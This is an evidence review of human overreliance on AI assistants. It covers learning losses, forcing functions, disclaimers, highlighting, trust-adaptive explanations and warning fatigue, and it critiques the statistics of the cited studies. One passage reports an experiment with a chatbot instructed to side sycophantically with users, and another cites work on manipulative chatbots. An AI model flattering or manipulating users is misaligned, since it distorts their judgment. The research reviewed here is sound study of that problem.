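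Liu and colleagues treat skipping problems as a sign of motivation, independent of ability. This seems doubtful, because people who don't know how to solve a problem have more reason to skip it. The control group had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many people in the AI group had mostly copied answers. Some people in the AI group may have skipped problems because they had learned less, and others because they were annoyed at losing a useful tool. The control group in Experiment 2 also lost a sidebar, but it contained nothing they hadn't already seen.

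People who used AI in the experiments did worse than people who practised without it, but this may be because they missed the practice, not because AI "impaired" an ability they already had. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need a third group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated. If that group did as badly as the AI group, the problem would be missed practice, which matters a great deal to a student but less to someone who already knows fractions.

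In Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues also asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant.

| Main use of the assistant | People | Solved alone | Skipped alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the differences between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints may not be causal, as Liu and colleagues caution. The people who ignored the assistant worked without AI, as the control group did, yet their solve rate on the final problems was 12 points higher, probably because they were better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less motivated from the start. The groups had similar scores on the initial test, but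 it consisted of only three easy problems.

### Answers and hints in the classroom

To test whether hints are less harmful than answers, researchers have to control who receives each. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with high school mathematics students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The study covered about 50 classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with GPT Base, an unrestricted assistant, some with GPT Tutor, which was built to give hints, and some without AI. All then took an exam without help.

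The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results relative to the students without AI:

| Assistant during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (unrestricted) | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 127% higher | About the same |

The exam results are better evidence that the form of help matters than Liu and colleagues' comparison, because Bastani and colleagues assigned the assistants, while Liu's participants chose answers or hints themselves. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the unrestricted assistant as a "crutch". The tutor raised practice scores much more than the unrestricted assistant did and avoided nearly all of the harm, but it did not improve exam scores.

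Students also misjudged how much they had learned. According to PsyPost, those with the unrestricted assistant did worse in the exam than their classmates but thought they had learned as much. Those with the tutor scored about the same as the students without AI but thought they had done better. Students who don't notice that they have fallen behind have no reason to feel less capable, so a loss of skill does not necessarily lower self-efficacy.

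### The proposed feedback loop

Some researchers suspect that reliance reinforces itself. One proposed mechanism is self-efficacy, where using a model makes people doubt that they can manage alone, and the doubt makes them use the model more. Yunus, Gay and Lee (2025) report "self-efficacy-driven dependency" among vocational students in Singapore in *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness*, but they designed their pilot to develop a chatbot with lecturers, not to test how self-efficacy affects reliance.

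The loop needs several links, and none has been tested directly from end to end.

| Link | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI lowers self-efficacy | Self-efficacy fell in Park and colleagues' writing sessions, but expected unaided scores did not change in Fernandes and colleagues' Study 1 | A randomised comparison with people who work alone |
| Lower self-efficacy leads to more use | Less confident planners asked for AI advice more often in the study by Colombatto and colleagues | An experiment that changes self-efficacy and then measures use |
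| More use leads people to accept more wrong answers | None of the studies in this section tested it | Planted errors after different amounts of use |
| The cycle repeats and grows | Nearly all the evidence comes from single sessions | Repeated measurements over weeks or months |

The evidence is therefore weak for a loop in which using an assistant makes people doubt themselves and self-doubt makes them use it more. There is better evidence for the first step of a loop involving skill. In both the classroom study and the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who practised with an unrestricted assistant did worse alone than people who practised without one. Doing worse could then give them more reason to use the assistant next time, whether or not they feel less capable. But Liu and colleagues never offered the assistant again after taking it away, so their experiments don't show whether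 the people who struggled would have relied on it more.

Liu and colleagues propose another self-reinforcing process. Someone used to getting answers in seconds may find unaided work more tiresome and so hand over more of it, which makes the next unaided task feel harder. They also suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. Liu and colleagues did not measure how hard the problems felt or how capable participants thought they were, so both explanations remain hypotheses.

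Trust could also sustain a loop. It rose during the writing sessions, and in experiments with planted errors it predicted whether users accepted wrong answers better than self-efficacy did. This loop would not require users to lose confidence in themselves. It might also be easier to break, since people in Rejc's study lost trust after early errors, but users would have to notice them.

An experiment could test these possibilities together by randomly assigning people to work with or without an assistant for several weeks, and regularly measuring their self-efficacy, trust and unaided skill. At the end, everyone could choose to use an assistant whose answers included some planted errors. If people who had worked with AI asked for more help and accepted more of the errors, that would be evidence of growing reliance. To test whether self-doubt was responsible, the researchers could show a randomly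 chosen half of each group how well they had done alone, and see whether those people then relied on the assistant less.

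## Tests of warnings, highlighting, withheld answers and pauses

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgments. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions because they make people think about a task before proceeding. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether cognitive forcing functions could also reduce overreliance on AI.

The participants, 199 online workers, saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. Each choice had about ten options. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. On a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

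Some participants saw this advice immediately. Others had one of three forcing functions:

- On demand: the advice appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- Update: the participant answered alone, then saw the advice and could change the answer.
- Wait: a message that the AI was processing the image stayed on screen for 30 seconds before the advice appeared.

The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

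| Outcome when the AI was wrong | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the ingredient the AI wrongly picked | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on both choices | – | 30% | 26% (difference not significant) |

Forcing functions cut overreliance on the first choice by 16 percentage points, and the three versions did not differ significantly. But people who used them found the right ingredient far less often than people who had no AI.

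The forcing functions also did not improve overall performance. Participants found the main source of carbohydrates 57% of the time with forcing functions and 56% without them. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, these averages imply that people did slightly worse with forcing functions when the advice was correct (roughly 67% compared with 72%).

### Who benefited and who objected

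Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the median score for need for cognition and concluded that forcing functions mainly helped the half who enjoy effortful thinking more. When the AI was wrong, this half got both choices right 11% of the time with forcing functions and 2% without. The other half improved only from 3% to about 6%, which could be due to chance. But on the first choice alone, both halves improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The researchers analysed each half separately, and a significant result in only one half does not show that the effects differed.

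When the advice appeared immediately, people with a high need for cognition followed more of the AI's wrong first choices than the others (77% vs. 50%). The others made more mistakes of their own, so they had fewer chances to repeat the AI's mistakes.

Participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average, they liked the forcing functions slightly less, but the difference was not significant. People with a high need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing functions significantly less, even though they seemed to benefit the most from them. A company that chooses an interface based on user ratings might therefore reject one that prevents errors.

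Forcing functions do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a 373-person experiment in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on assessments of violence risk in psychiatry. They were least effective for participants with a low need for cognition.

### Three remedies for language-model advice

Bo and colleagues compared three remedies in their two-stage experiment with 400 participants, about 100 of whom formed a control group that received ordinary advice from GPT-4o. Everyone answered two LSAT logic questions and estimated how many objects were in each of two jars. Good and bad advice were about equally common. Participants earned $1.28 plus up to 26 cents for correct answers.

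The first remedy was a disclaimer that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Every reply carried the same wording, so users could not tell from it which replies were wrong.

The second remedy highlighted uncertain words. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and calculates a probability for each. Bo and colleagues coloured a token red if its probability was below about 37% (a log probability below −1), and pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. The colours showed participants that a word was uncertain or slightly uncertain, but not how the researchers had measured this. A token can have a low probability even when the claim is not doubtful, because the model may divide the probability between two words that mean the same thing.

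The third remedy, the implicit answer, withheld the model's conclusion. For the logic questions, GPT-4o argued for an option without stating it. For the jars, Bo and colleagues deleted the last step of the calculation, so participants had to finish it themselves to get the model's answer.

The table gives the results for the logic questions, using Bo and colleagues' broader version of RSR. The p-values compare each remedy with ordinary advice.

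| Advice | Followed good advice (RAIR) | Resisted bad advice (RSR) | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 (p = 0.2) | 0.56 (p = 0.05) | 1.62 (p = 0.04) |
| Highlighting | 0.52 (p = 0.1) | 0.62 (p = 0.01) | 1.35 (p = 0.2) |
| Implicit answer | 0.58 (p = 0.2) | 0.63 (p = 0.002) | 1.54 (p = 0.09) |

The control group, which received ordinary advice, followed 66% of the good advice and 56% of the bad. Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced the share of bad advice people followed, to 38% and 37% respectively. They also seemed to reduce the share of good advice people followed, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly raised the ratio, and people who saw it followed good advice slightly more often than the control group did.

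Surprisingly, the simplest remedy, the disclaimer, did best. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to discourage habitual reliance. But the evidence is thin, because the result comes from two questions and would not be significant after a simple correction for comparing three remedies. Final accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups either. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if everyone had chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

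### What changed with the jars

The disclaimer did not have the same advantage in the jar task. For that task, Bo and colleagues counted advice as good if following it would bring a person's first estimate closer to the true number. The table shows the appropriate reliance ratio under each of their three definitions of following advice.

| How far the estimate had to move toward the advice | Ordinary | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
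|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost any distance | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| More than halfway | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| Nearly all the way | 1.45 | 1.91 | 1.34 | 1.03 |

None of the nine differences from ordinary advice was significant. Under the strictest definition, the disclaimer did help people resist bad advice, raising relative self-reliance (RSR) from 0.68 to 0.79. Under the same definition, highlighting made people less willing to adopt good advice in full, and relative AI reliance (RAIR) fell from 0.47 to 0.30.

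Implicit answers had the largest effects, both good and bad. When almost any movement toward the model's answer counted as reliance, RSR rose from 0.15 to 0.43 but RAIR fell from 0.91 to 0.67. When an estimate had to move more than halfway to count, RAIR fell from 0.80 to 0.45. The published p-value for this drop is 0.17, which looks like a misprint, because the smaller drop from 0.91 to 0.67 has a p-value below 0.001.

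Some of this apparent rejection may have been arithmetic error, since a person who tried to follow the advice but miscalculated could end up with an estimate far from the recommended one. Others may have decided the calculation wasn't worth doing for a few cents. Withholding part of an answer can also hide the step that would reveal a mistake. *AI Watchdog* cites work in which partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

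Participants who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as the control group, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer. Those who saw highlighting took significantly longer, and those given implicit answers took nearly twice as long in the jar task. The extra time did not produce a significantly better ratio in either task.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people chose wrongly between their own answer and the model's than when they chose correctly. Among the individual groups, this difference was significant only for highlighting. But with the disclaimer, people who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was bad. In the jar task, only implicit answers kept confidence in line with the quality of people's choices.

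The control group gave the advice the highest ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and how much it raised their confidence. Highlighting was the only remedy that significantly lowered all three ratings, which suggests that the coloured words made people doubt the model in general. This doubt would explain why they also seemed to reject more of its good advice.

### Remedies that respond to trust

The remedies above appeared regardless of how inclined a person was to accept the AI's output. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested remedies that appeared only when a person's trust in the AI was very low or very high.

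Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four possible diagnoses. Each participant answered each of 30 problems alone, then again after seeing a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. This rating determined what they saw on the next problem.

| Trust rating | Explanations | Pauses |
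|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer | A message that the AI was thinking, for 10 seconds before the advice |
| 5–8 | None | None |
| 9–10 | One or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong | A 10-second wait after the advice, before the final answer |

Without any remedy, doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

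Srinivasan and Thomason report in their abstract that the explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. The reductions ranged from 9% to 38% across three settings: doctors, laypeople with a well-calibrated AI, and laypeople with an overconfident one. This range covers only cases in which participants rated their trust at 4 or lower and initially disagreed with the AI. Counter-explanations at moments of high trust reduced inappropriate reliance by 19% to 36%. The improvements were generally smaller when Srinivasan and Thomason included disagreements at every level of trust.

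The measure adds the share of correct advice that people reject to the share of wrong advice that they accept, so it can reach 200%. Because it weights the two shares equally, it can fall even when people make more errors overall. Suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, and a remedy lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points but raises rejection of correct advice by 10. The measure falls by 10 points, but people make one more error because they avoid six and make seven new ones.

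The study also measured accuracy, which rose by 10% to 19% with supporting explanations at low trust and by 8% to 20% with counter-explanations at high trust, so the improvement did not appear only in the summed measure. The groups were small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors per condition. In most conditions, fewer than five people had enough cases of low or high trust for the researchers to calculate the summed measure for each person separately.

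The comparison is also less reliable than random assignment would normally make it, because participants' trust changed as they worked and the remedies may have influenced it. Low-trust cases in one group may therefore involve different kinds of people and problems from those in another.

Showing explanations selectively worked better than always showing them. Showing supporting explanations on every problem lowered the doctors' overall accuracy. GPT-4o had written a convincing case for each option, correct or not, so participants who always saw explanations read many persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

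The researchers tested pauses only with laypeople and the well-calibrated AI. Making people wait after seeing the advice reduced inappropriate reliance when their trust was high. Showing a message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low. Supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, so some of their benefit may have come from the extra time rather than the text.

A final test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, instead of the simulated AI, with 30 people in each group. At low trust, rejection of correct advice fell from 65% to 44%. At high trust, acceptance of wrong advice fell from 56% to 42%. Accuracy across these cases combined rose from 58% to 68%.

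All these results depend on people reporting their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to infer trust from the record of answers, such as using the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. On new data, the estimates correlated with the real ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51, and none reliably identified low or high trust. A chatbot would therefore have to keep asking users how much they trust it. Unlike these participants, chatbot users also seldom learn right away whether the last answer was correct.

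### Rejecting good advice along with bad

A remedy that makes people generally more suspicious will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on how often the advice is right, as with scepticism in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The table applies the rates from Bo and colleagues' logic questions to 100 cases in which a person and the model disagree. A decision is good if the person follows correct advice or resists incorrect advice.

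| Advice | Good decisions if the model is right in 50 cases | Good decisions if it is right in 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.0 | 63.8 |
| Disclaimer | 63.5 | 69.5 |
| Highlighting | 57.0 | 53.0 |
| Implicit answer | 60.5 | 58.5 |

Every remedy helps when the model is right in half of its disagreements with users. When it is right in 90% of them, highlighting causes about 11 more bad decisions per 100 disagreements than ordinary advice does, and implicit answers cause about five more. Highlighting stops helping when the model is right in more than about 56% of disagreements, and implicit answers stop helping above about 70%. These thresholds are rough because the drops in reliance on good advice were uncertain and people might react differently to a more accurate model.

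The two kinds of error may also differ in how much harm they do. Bo and colleagues argue that preventing overreliance matters more in medicine and law, where a single mistake can do great harm, but that avoiding underreliance may become the priority as AI surpasses people. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company selling an AI to doctors may worry most about overreliance, because it could be liable for the results. Patients have reason to care about both errors.

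Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* sets product teams three goals: give users realistic expectations of the system, signal when they should check its output, and make checking easier. It warns that many remedies can backfire. For example, the mere presence of sources can make people trust an answer more. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) therefore consider it essential to test remedies with users.

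Highlighting needs testing because its effects vary between studies. Passi and colleagues describe an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) in which people researched cars with a language model. Highlighting low-probability tokens more than doubled their accuracy, especially where the model had made mistakes. In a study of code completion by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), the same kind of highlighting did not help programmers, but highlighting code that was likely to need editing did. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, highlighting uncertain words even increased agreement with the AI.

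The difference may arise because some highlights are easier to act on than others. People can easily check a car's dimensions once they are highlighted, and programmers can act on highlighted code that probably needs editing. But when a word in a logical argument is highlighted, readers still have to work out whether the argument fails.

Passi and colleagues cite work by Goyal and colleagues (2023) in which background information from outside the model reduced agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%. But the information also made people more confident in their judgments, even when it was incorrect. Passi and colleagues advise against adding every remedy to one product, because the combined effort and friction could make matters worse.

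### Habituation to warnings

People may stop noticing a warning they see all the time. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and acknowledge that their disclaimer might stop working in long-term use. Each participant saw it only four times, while a regular chatbot user may see a similar line thousands of times, mostly beside answers that turn out to be fine. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to work best for new users or for tools people use occasionally.

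None of the experiments in this section tracked a warning's effect on wrong answers over months of use. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) offers only very weak evidence for the "banner blindness" it claims to have found. The study asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice with a disclaimer in one of three styles or with none. For passages about AI, the average influence rating was 3.11 out of 5 for a banner at the top and 3.12 for no disclaimer. A difference of 0.01 is not evidence of habituation, and the 3.12 rating for a disclaimer that did not exist suggests that participants could not judge a disclaimer's influence. Some participants said that a disclaimer made the AI seem more honest, which is one way a warning could increase trust.

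People can also remember warnings that they never saw. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested labels on persuasive chatbots. In the group without a label, 29.5% (150 of 509 people) later reported seeing one that identified the chatbot as AI. Perhaps such labels are now so familiar that people assume they were there. If so, asking users whether they noticed a warning is a poor way to test whether it works.

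In the same experiment, a label disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade reduced persuasion, though only 79% of those who saw the label recalled it correctly. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* found less benefit from a specific warning.

In that 2026 experiment, 2,800 participants discussed a real dispute with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning about sycophancy, and others saw the same warning with a statement of the harm sycophancy can do. The warnings changed what participants thought of the chatbot, but not how much it influenced how right they felt or whether they intended to repair the relationship.

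In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in everyday use. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users used a browser extension that sent each exchange to a second language model for checking. A small label under the reply showed whether the second model had found a problem, such as overconfidence, flattery or a possible fabrication. Users could click the label to see the reason and the passage concerned. The designers hoped that users would habituate less to specific warnings than to general ones.

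Nearly all the users reported greater awareness of possible harms, but this did not necessarily lead to a discernible change in behaviour. Everyday chats seldom have an answer key, so it is hard for such a study to show whether people accept fewer wrong answers. Two weeks is longer than a single session but still short for studying habituation.

Interrupting people less often can limit both habituation and annoyance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, and Ibrahim and colleagues recommend friction at critical decision points. This requires a system that can detect when its answer is likely to be wrong. If the system assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, people will get no warning when they need one, and they may take its absence as a sign that the answer is safe.

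### Answering first

The two-stage design, in which people answer before seeing the model's advice, may itself reduce overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues used it as one of their three forcing functions, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that it can act as one. All participants in the experiments by Bo and colleagues and by Srinivasan and Thomason, including those in the control groups, answered first. Srinivasan and Thomason also made people wait ten seconds before giving that answer.

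The other remedies in those two experiments were therefore added to an existing forcing function. A disclaimer might help more when people have not yet thought about the question, because they have more overreliance to correct, or it might help less, because they have no answer of their own to compare with the advice. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to answer first or see the advice immediately, with and without a disclaimer in each case.

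Having people answer before they see the model's advice does not prevent overreliance. Bo and colleagues' control group answered every logic question first and still followed 56% of the bad advice that contradicted their answers. The method suits a doctor making a diagnosis or a student attempting a problem better than someone looking up a fact, who may have no first answer to give.

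## Tests of questions, justifications and reflection in open-ended work

An essay writer has no single answer to record before seeing the model's, but can still start the work alone. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), an experiment from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, gave essay writers access to a language model throughout the session, only early on, only late, or not at all. It also gave some writers enough time for the task and others too little.

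With too little time, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays. With enough time, they tended to write worse ones than people who began alone, though this was only a trend. When people had enough time, late access also reduced myside bias, the tendency to favour arguments for one's own position, compared with no access, and they still produced about as many arguments. According to Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, early access could anchor which information and positions people went on to consider.

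Starting without the model seems to suit people who have time to think, but may hurt those on a tight deadline. However, the experiment measured essay scores, not how many of the model's errors people accepted.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Some AI tools show the user a plan before or alongside the finished work, so the user can check the approach. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether cognitive forcing functions could make people review such plans more carefully. Each of their 214 online participants reviewed five writing tasks. For each task, GPT-4o had prepared a plan of four to six steps and a matching draft. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

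In one task, participants had to report to a design team on user reviews of a productivity app. Many reviewers complained that notes did not sync or that reminders disappeared. But the plan's fifth step was to emphasise the positives, and the draft described users as largely happy. The other faulty plans left out the follow-up actions from a council meeting and added irrelevant steps to a news summary.

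Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. What they saw next depended on their group:

- Assumptions (45 people): the user clicked "Reflect Assumptions" beside at least one step, then ticked possible assumptions behind it or typed another. For the fifth step, one option was that highlighting positives "maintains team confidence and that is most important". The other was that a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive.
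- What-if (50 people): the user picked the most critical step, then typed a few words about what would happen if it failed or changed. "No impact" was an acceptable answer.
- Both (59 people): the user answered the assumption questions, then the what-if questions.
- Control (60 people): the user clicked "Proceed".

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it, and could earn a bonus for good feedback. The researchers compared this feedback with the planted errors. They counted accepting a faulty plan or draft as overreliance and rejecting an error-free one as underreliance.

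Overreliance was significantly lower in the assumptions group than in the what-if group (p = 0.008), and the reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, which had a plain "Proceed" button, so the result does not show that assumption questions reduced overreliance relative to control. The abstract nevertheless says that they reduced it. The test appears to treat each person's three judgments as independent, which can overstate the evidence.

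A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, gives the opposite ranking. Its estimated accuracy is 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. It also estimates that people did better on faulty plans than on error-free ones, whereas in the raw results they did worse. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had coded wrong answers as correct. Even then, one of its tests would favour assumption questions over the control condition and another would show no significant difference.

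### Why the assumption questions did better

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that assumptions are easy to examine because they are already part of each step. To answer a what-if question, people have to imagine a different plan and work out its consequences, which takes more effort. The researchers interviewed 12 people separately, and one called the what-if questions "more mental work than I expected".

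The assumption questions may also have given people a hint. GPT-4o wrote different options for each step, while the what-if questions always followed the same template. Anyone who opened the fifth step of the app report read about a balanced view of positives and negatives, which comes close to naming the planted error. The group with both sets of questions could see the same hints but did not do significantly better than the control group. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the extra questions divided people's attention.

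Users found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumption questions, but the difference was not significant. The group that answered both sets gave significantly higher helpfulness ratings than either of the other groups. This group shows the clearest mismatch between ratings and results, because the combined questions had no measurable benefit. In the interviews, where people tried the two kinds of question separately, six preferred the assumption questions and four the what-if questions. Those four typically said that imagining a failed step exposed weaknesses in the plan.

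### Written reasons for each decision

Requiring a reason has stronger support. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran an experiment in a university data science course. Students spent up to 20 minutes writing a short proposal for a data analysis. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 make four sound and four flawed suggestions for improving each proposal. The flawed suggestions offered a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and an unsuitable structure.

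One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

| Outcome | Decision only | Decision with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% (difference not significant) |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% (difference not significant) |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
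| Median time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who gave reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions of all four kinds. They accepted at least as many sound suggestions as the other group, so they did not become more suspicious of AI advice in general.

A third group could accept the whole list of suggestions at once, as in many commercial tools, and 32% did so. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31% accepted them all, so the extra clicks apparently did little to make students more selective.

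### What the shallow reasons imply

Many of the written reasons showed little thought. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". Others applied a general rule, for example that extra evidence is always good, without checking whether it suited their proposal. Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary".

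Students could make the correct decision for poor reasons. Among those who rejected the fabricated theory, only 14 mentioned a factual problem. Another common reason was that the theory contradicted the student's hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and this was the only reason 18 students gave. A student who rejects evidence because it contradicts their argument may also reject a sound counterargument.

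Tao and colleagues conclude that asking students to articulate their reasoning was what helped, but acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate this from the effects of the extra time or the hint that some suggestions might be bad. The students gave shallow reasons, which makes articulation a less convincing explanation. Perhaps they reread suggestions because they knew they would have to defend their decisions, and this helped even when they wrote very little. They may also have thought more carefully than their brief notes show.

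Writing reasons may have helped only by slowing students down. Tao and colleagues propose testing this with another group that writes something equally long but unrelated to the quality of the suggestions. If that group also accepted fewer flawed suggestions, slowing students down would be enough to produce the effect. The activity was ungraded, so students might write better reasons if a teacher marked them. The researchers did not check whether the revised proposals were better.

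### Clarifying questions from the assistant

Assistants also ask clarifying questions to find out what the user wants before they answer. These questions can improve the answer, but in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues they led people to check it less.

Half of the 180 participants received their replies immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install a smart lock themselves. The researchers deliberately made 360 of the 540 replies break a requirement, so the figure is not an estimate of how often assistants make such errors.

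| Outcome | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies in which people named the error | 38% | 30% (difference not significant) |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

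Some of the extra acceptance was probably reasonable. The assistant followed people's preferences when it had asked about them and chose at random when it had not. People who answered questions therefore had less to change, and requests based on personal taste fell from 19% of replies to 11%. People who answered questions also left more of the faulty paragraphs unmarked (66% versus 57%), but this difference could be due to chance. The evidence that clarifying questions reduced checking is stronger than the evidence that they made people miss more errors overall.

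The location of the error made a clearer difference. The assistant asked about two of the three choices in each decision. When the error concerned one of those two, people left the faulty paragraph unmarked 72% of the time and named the error 23% of the time, compared with 59% and 37% when it concerned the third. Someone who had asked to install the lock themselves might notice that the reply respected this but miss that the lock would arrive after the deadline.

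Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may feel a topic is settled once they have discussed it, or that a paragraph may look right to them because it follows their preference. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. General trust in the assistant did not differ measurably between the groups.

The planted errors were also relatively easy to find, because people could compare the reply with a list of requirements on the same screen. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted a source.

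### Deep3

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested whether a chatbot could help people learn by making them do more of the thinking. Their system, Deep3, had three modes:

- Future-self explanations: after each answer, the user explained it back in their own words and received feedback.
- Contrastive learning: the user could respond to counterarguments and plausible wrong answers.
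- Guided hints: the chatbot pointed toward the next step instead of giving the solution.

The researchers randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to one of these modes or a standard chatbot. Participants learned an academic concept and solved a logic puzzle about coins and a balance scale, and a researcher graded their understanding of each. The chatbot's answers contained no planted errors, so the study measured learning and self-assessment rather than whether people notice wrong answers.

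On the puzzle, people with the standard chatbot averaged 1.4 out of 4, and those with guided hints scored about 45% higher (p = 0.002). On the concept, no mode did significantly better than the standard chatbot.

People with the standard chatbot were also the most overconfident about the concept. They rated their understanding at 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3. On a scale from 0 to 100, their rating was 91 and their score 63. For future-self explanations, the figures were 83 and 79. The smaller gap is encouraging, but these are group averages, which can match even if individuals misjudge themselves.

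Eleftheriou and colleagues state in their abstract that future-self explanations imposed a higher workload, but workload ratings did not differ significantly between the four groups, and neither did ratings of trust or user experience. They also write that people given these explanations finished the concept task faster, but the sign of the test statistic, if read as in their other comparisons, suggests that these people were slower.

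The three modes also gave shorter answers than the standard chatbot and offered quizzes and summaries, which could account for some of the learning. Participants rarely used the buttons for hints and solutions, so any benefit of the guided mode must have come mainly from the conversation.

### Friction at each chat turn

Chen and Gero tested six interfaces that made every exchange with a chatbot harder. Their 24 participants each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words: one with each interface, one with ordinary ChatGPT and one alone. After each paragraph, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt that the writing was their own. The average rating with ordinary ChatGPT was 2.0.

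| Interface | What the user had to do | Increase in ownership over ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| User Echo | Draft a tentative reply before seeing the model's | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 |
| Timer Lockout | Unlock the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
| Less is More | Work with replies of one sentence | 1.38 |
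| Elenchus | Respond to questions, because the model gave no answers | 2.25 |

All six interfaces increased workload, frustration and writing time compared with ChatGPT. On average, each also took longer than writing alone. People felt the most ownership when they wrote alone, and they later recalled 88% of what they had written that way, compared with 38% of what they had written with ChatGPT. Elenchus came closest to writing alone, at about 78%. People who want to feel ownership of a short opinion paragraph and remember it may have little reason to use a chatbot if the paragraph needs no outside facts.

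The restrictions did not always make people think. One participant padded prompts with strings of letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted the model's earlier text back in. A participant who used Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal reported thinking about how to cope with losing the text instead of developing ideas. Others found the demands useful, especially Elenchus's questions about a topic on which they had not yet formed a view.

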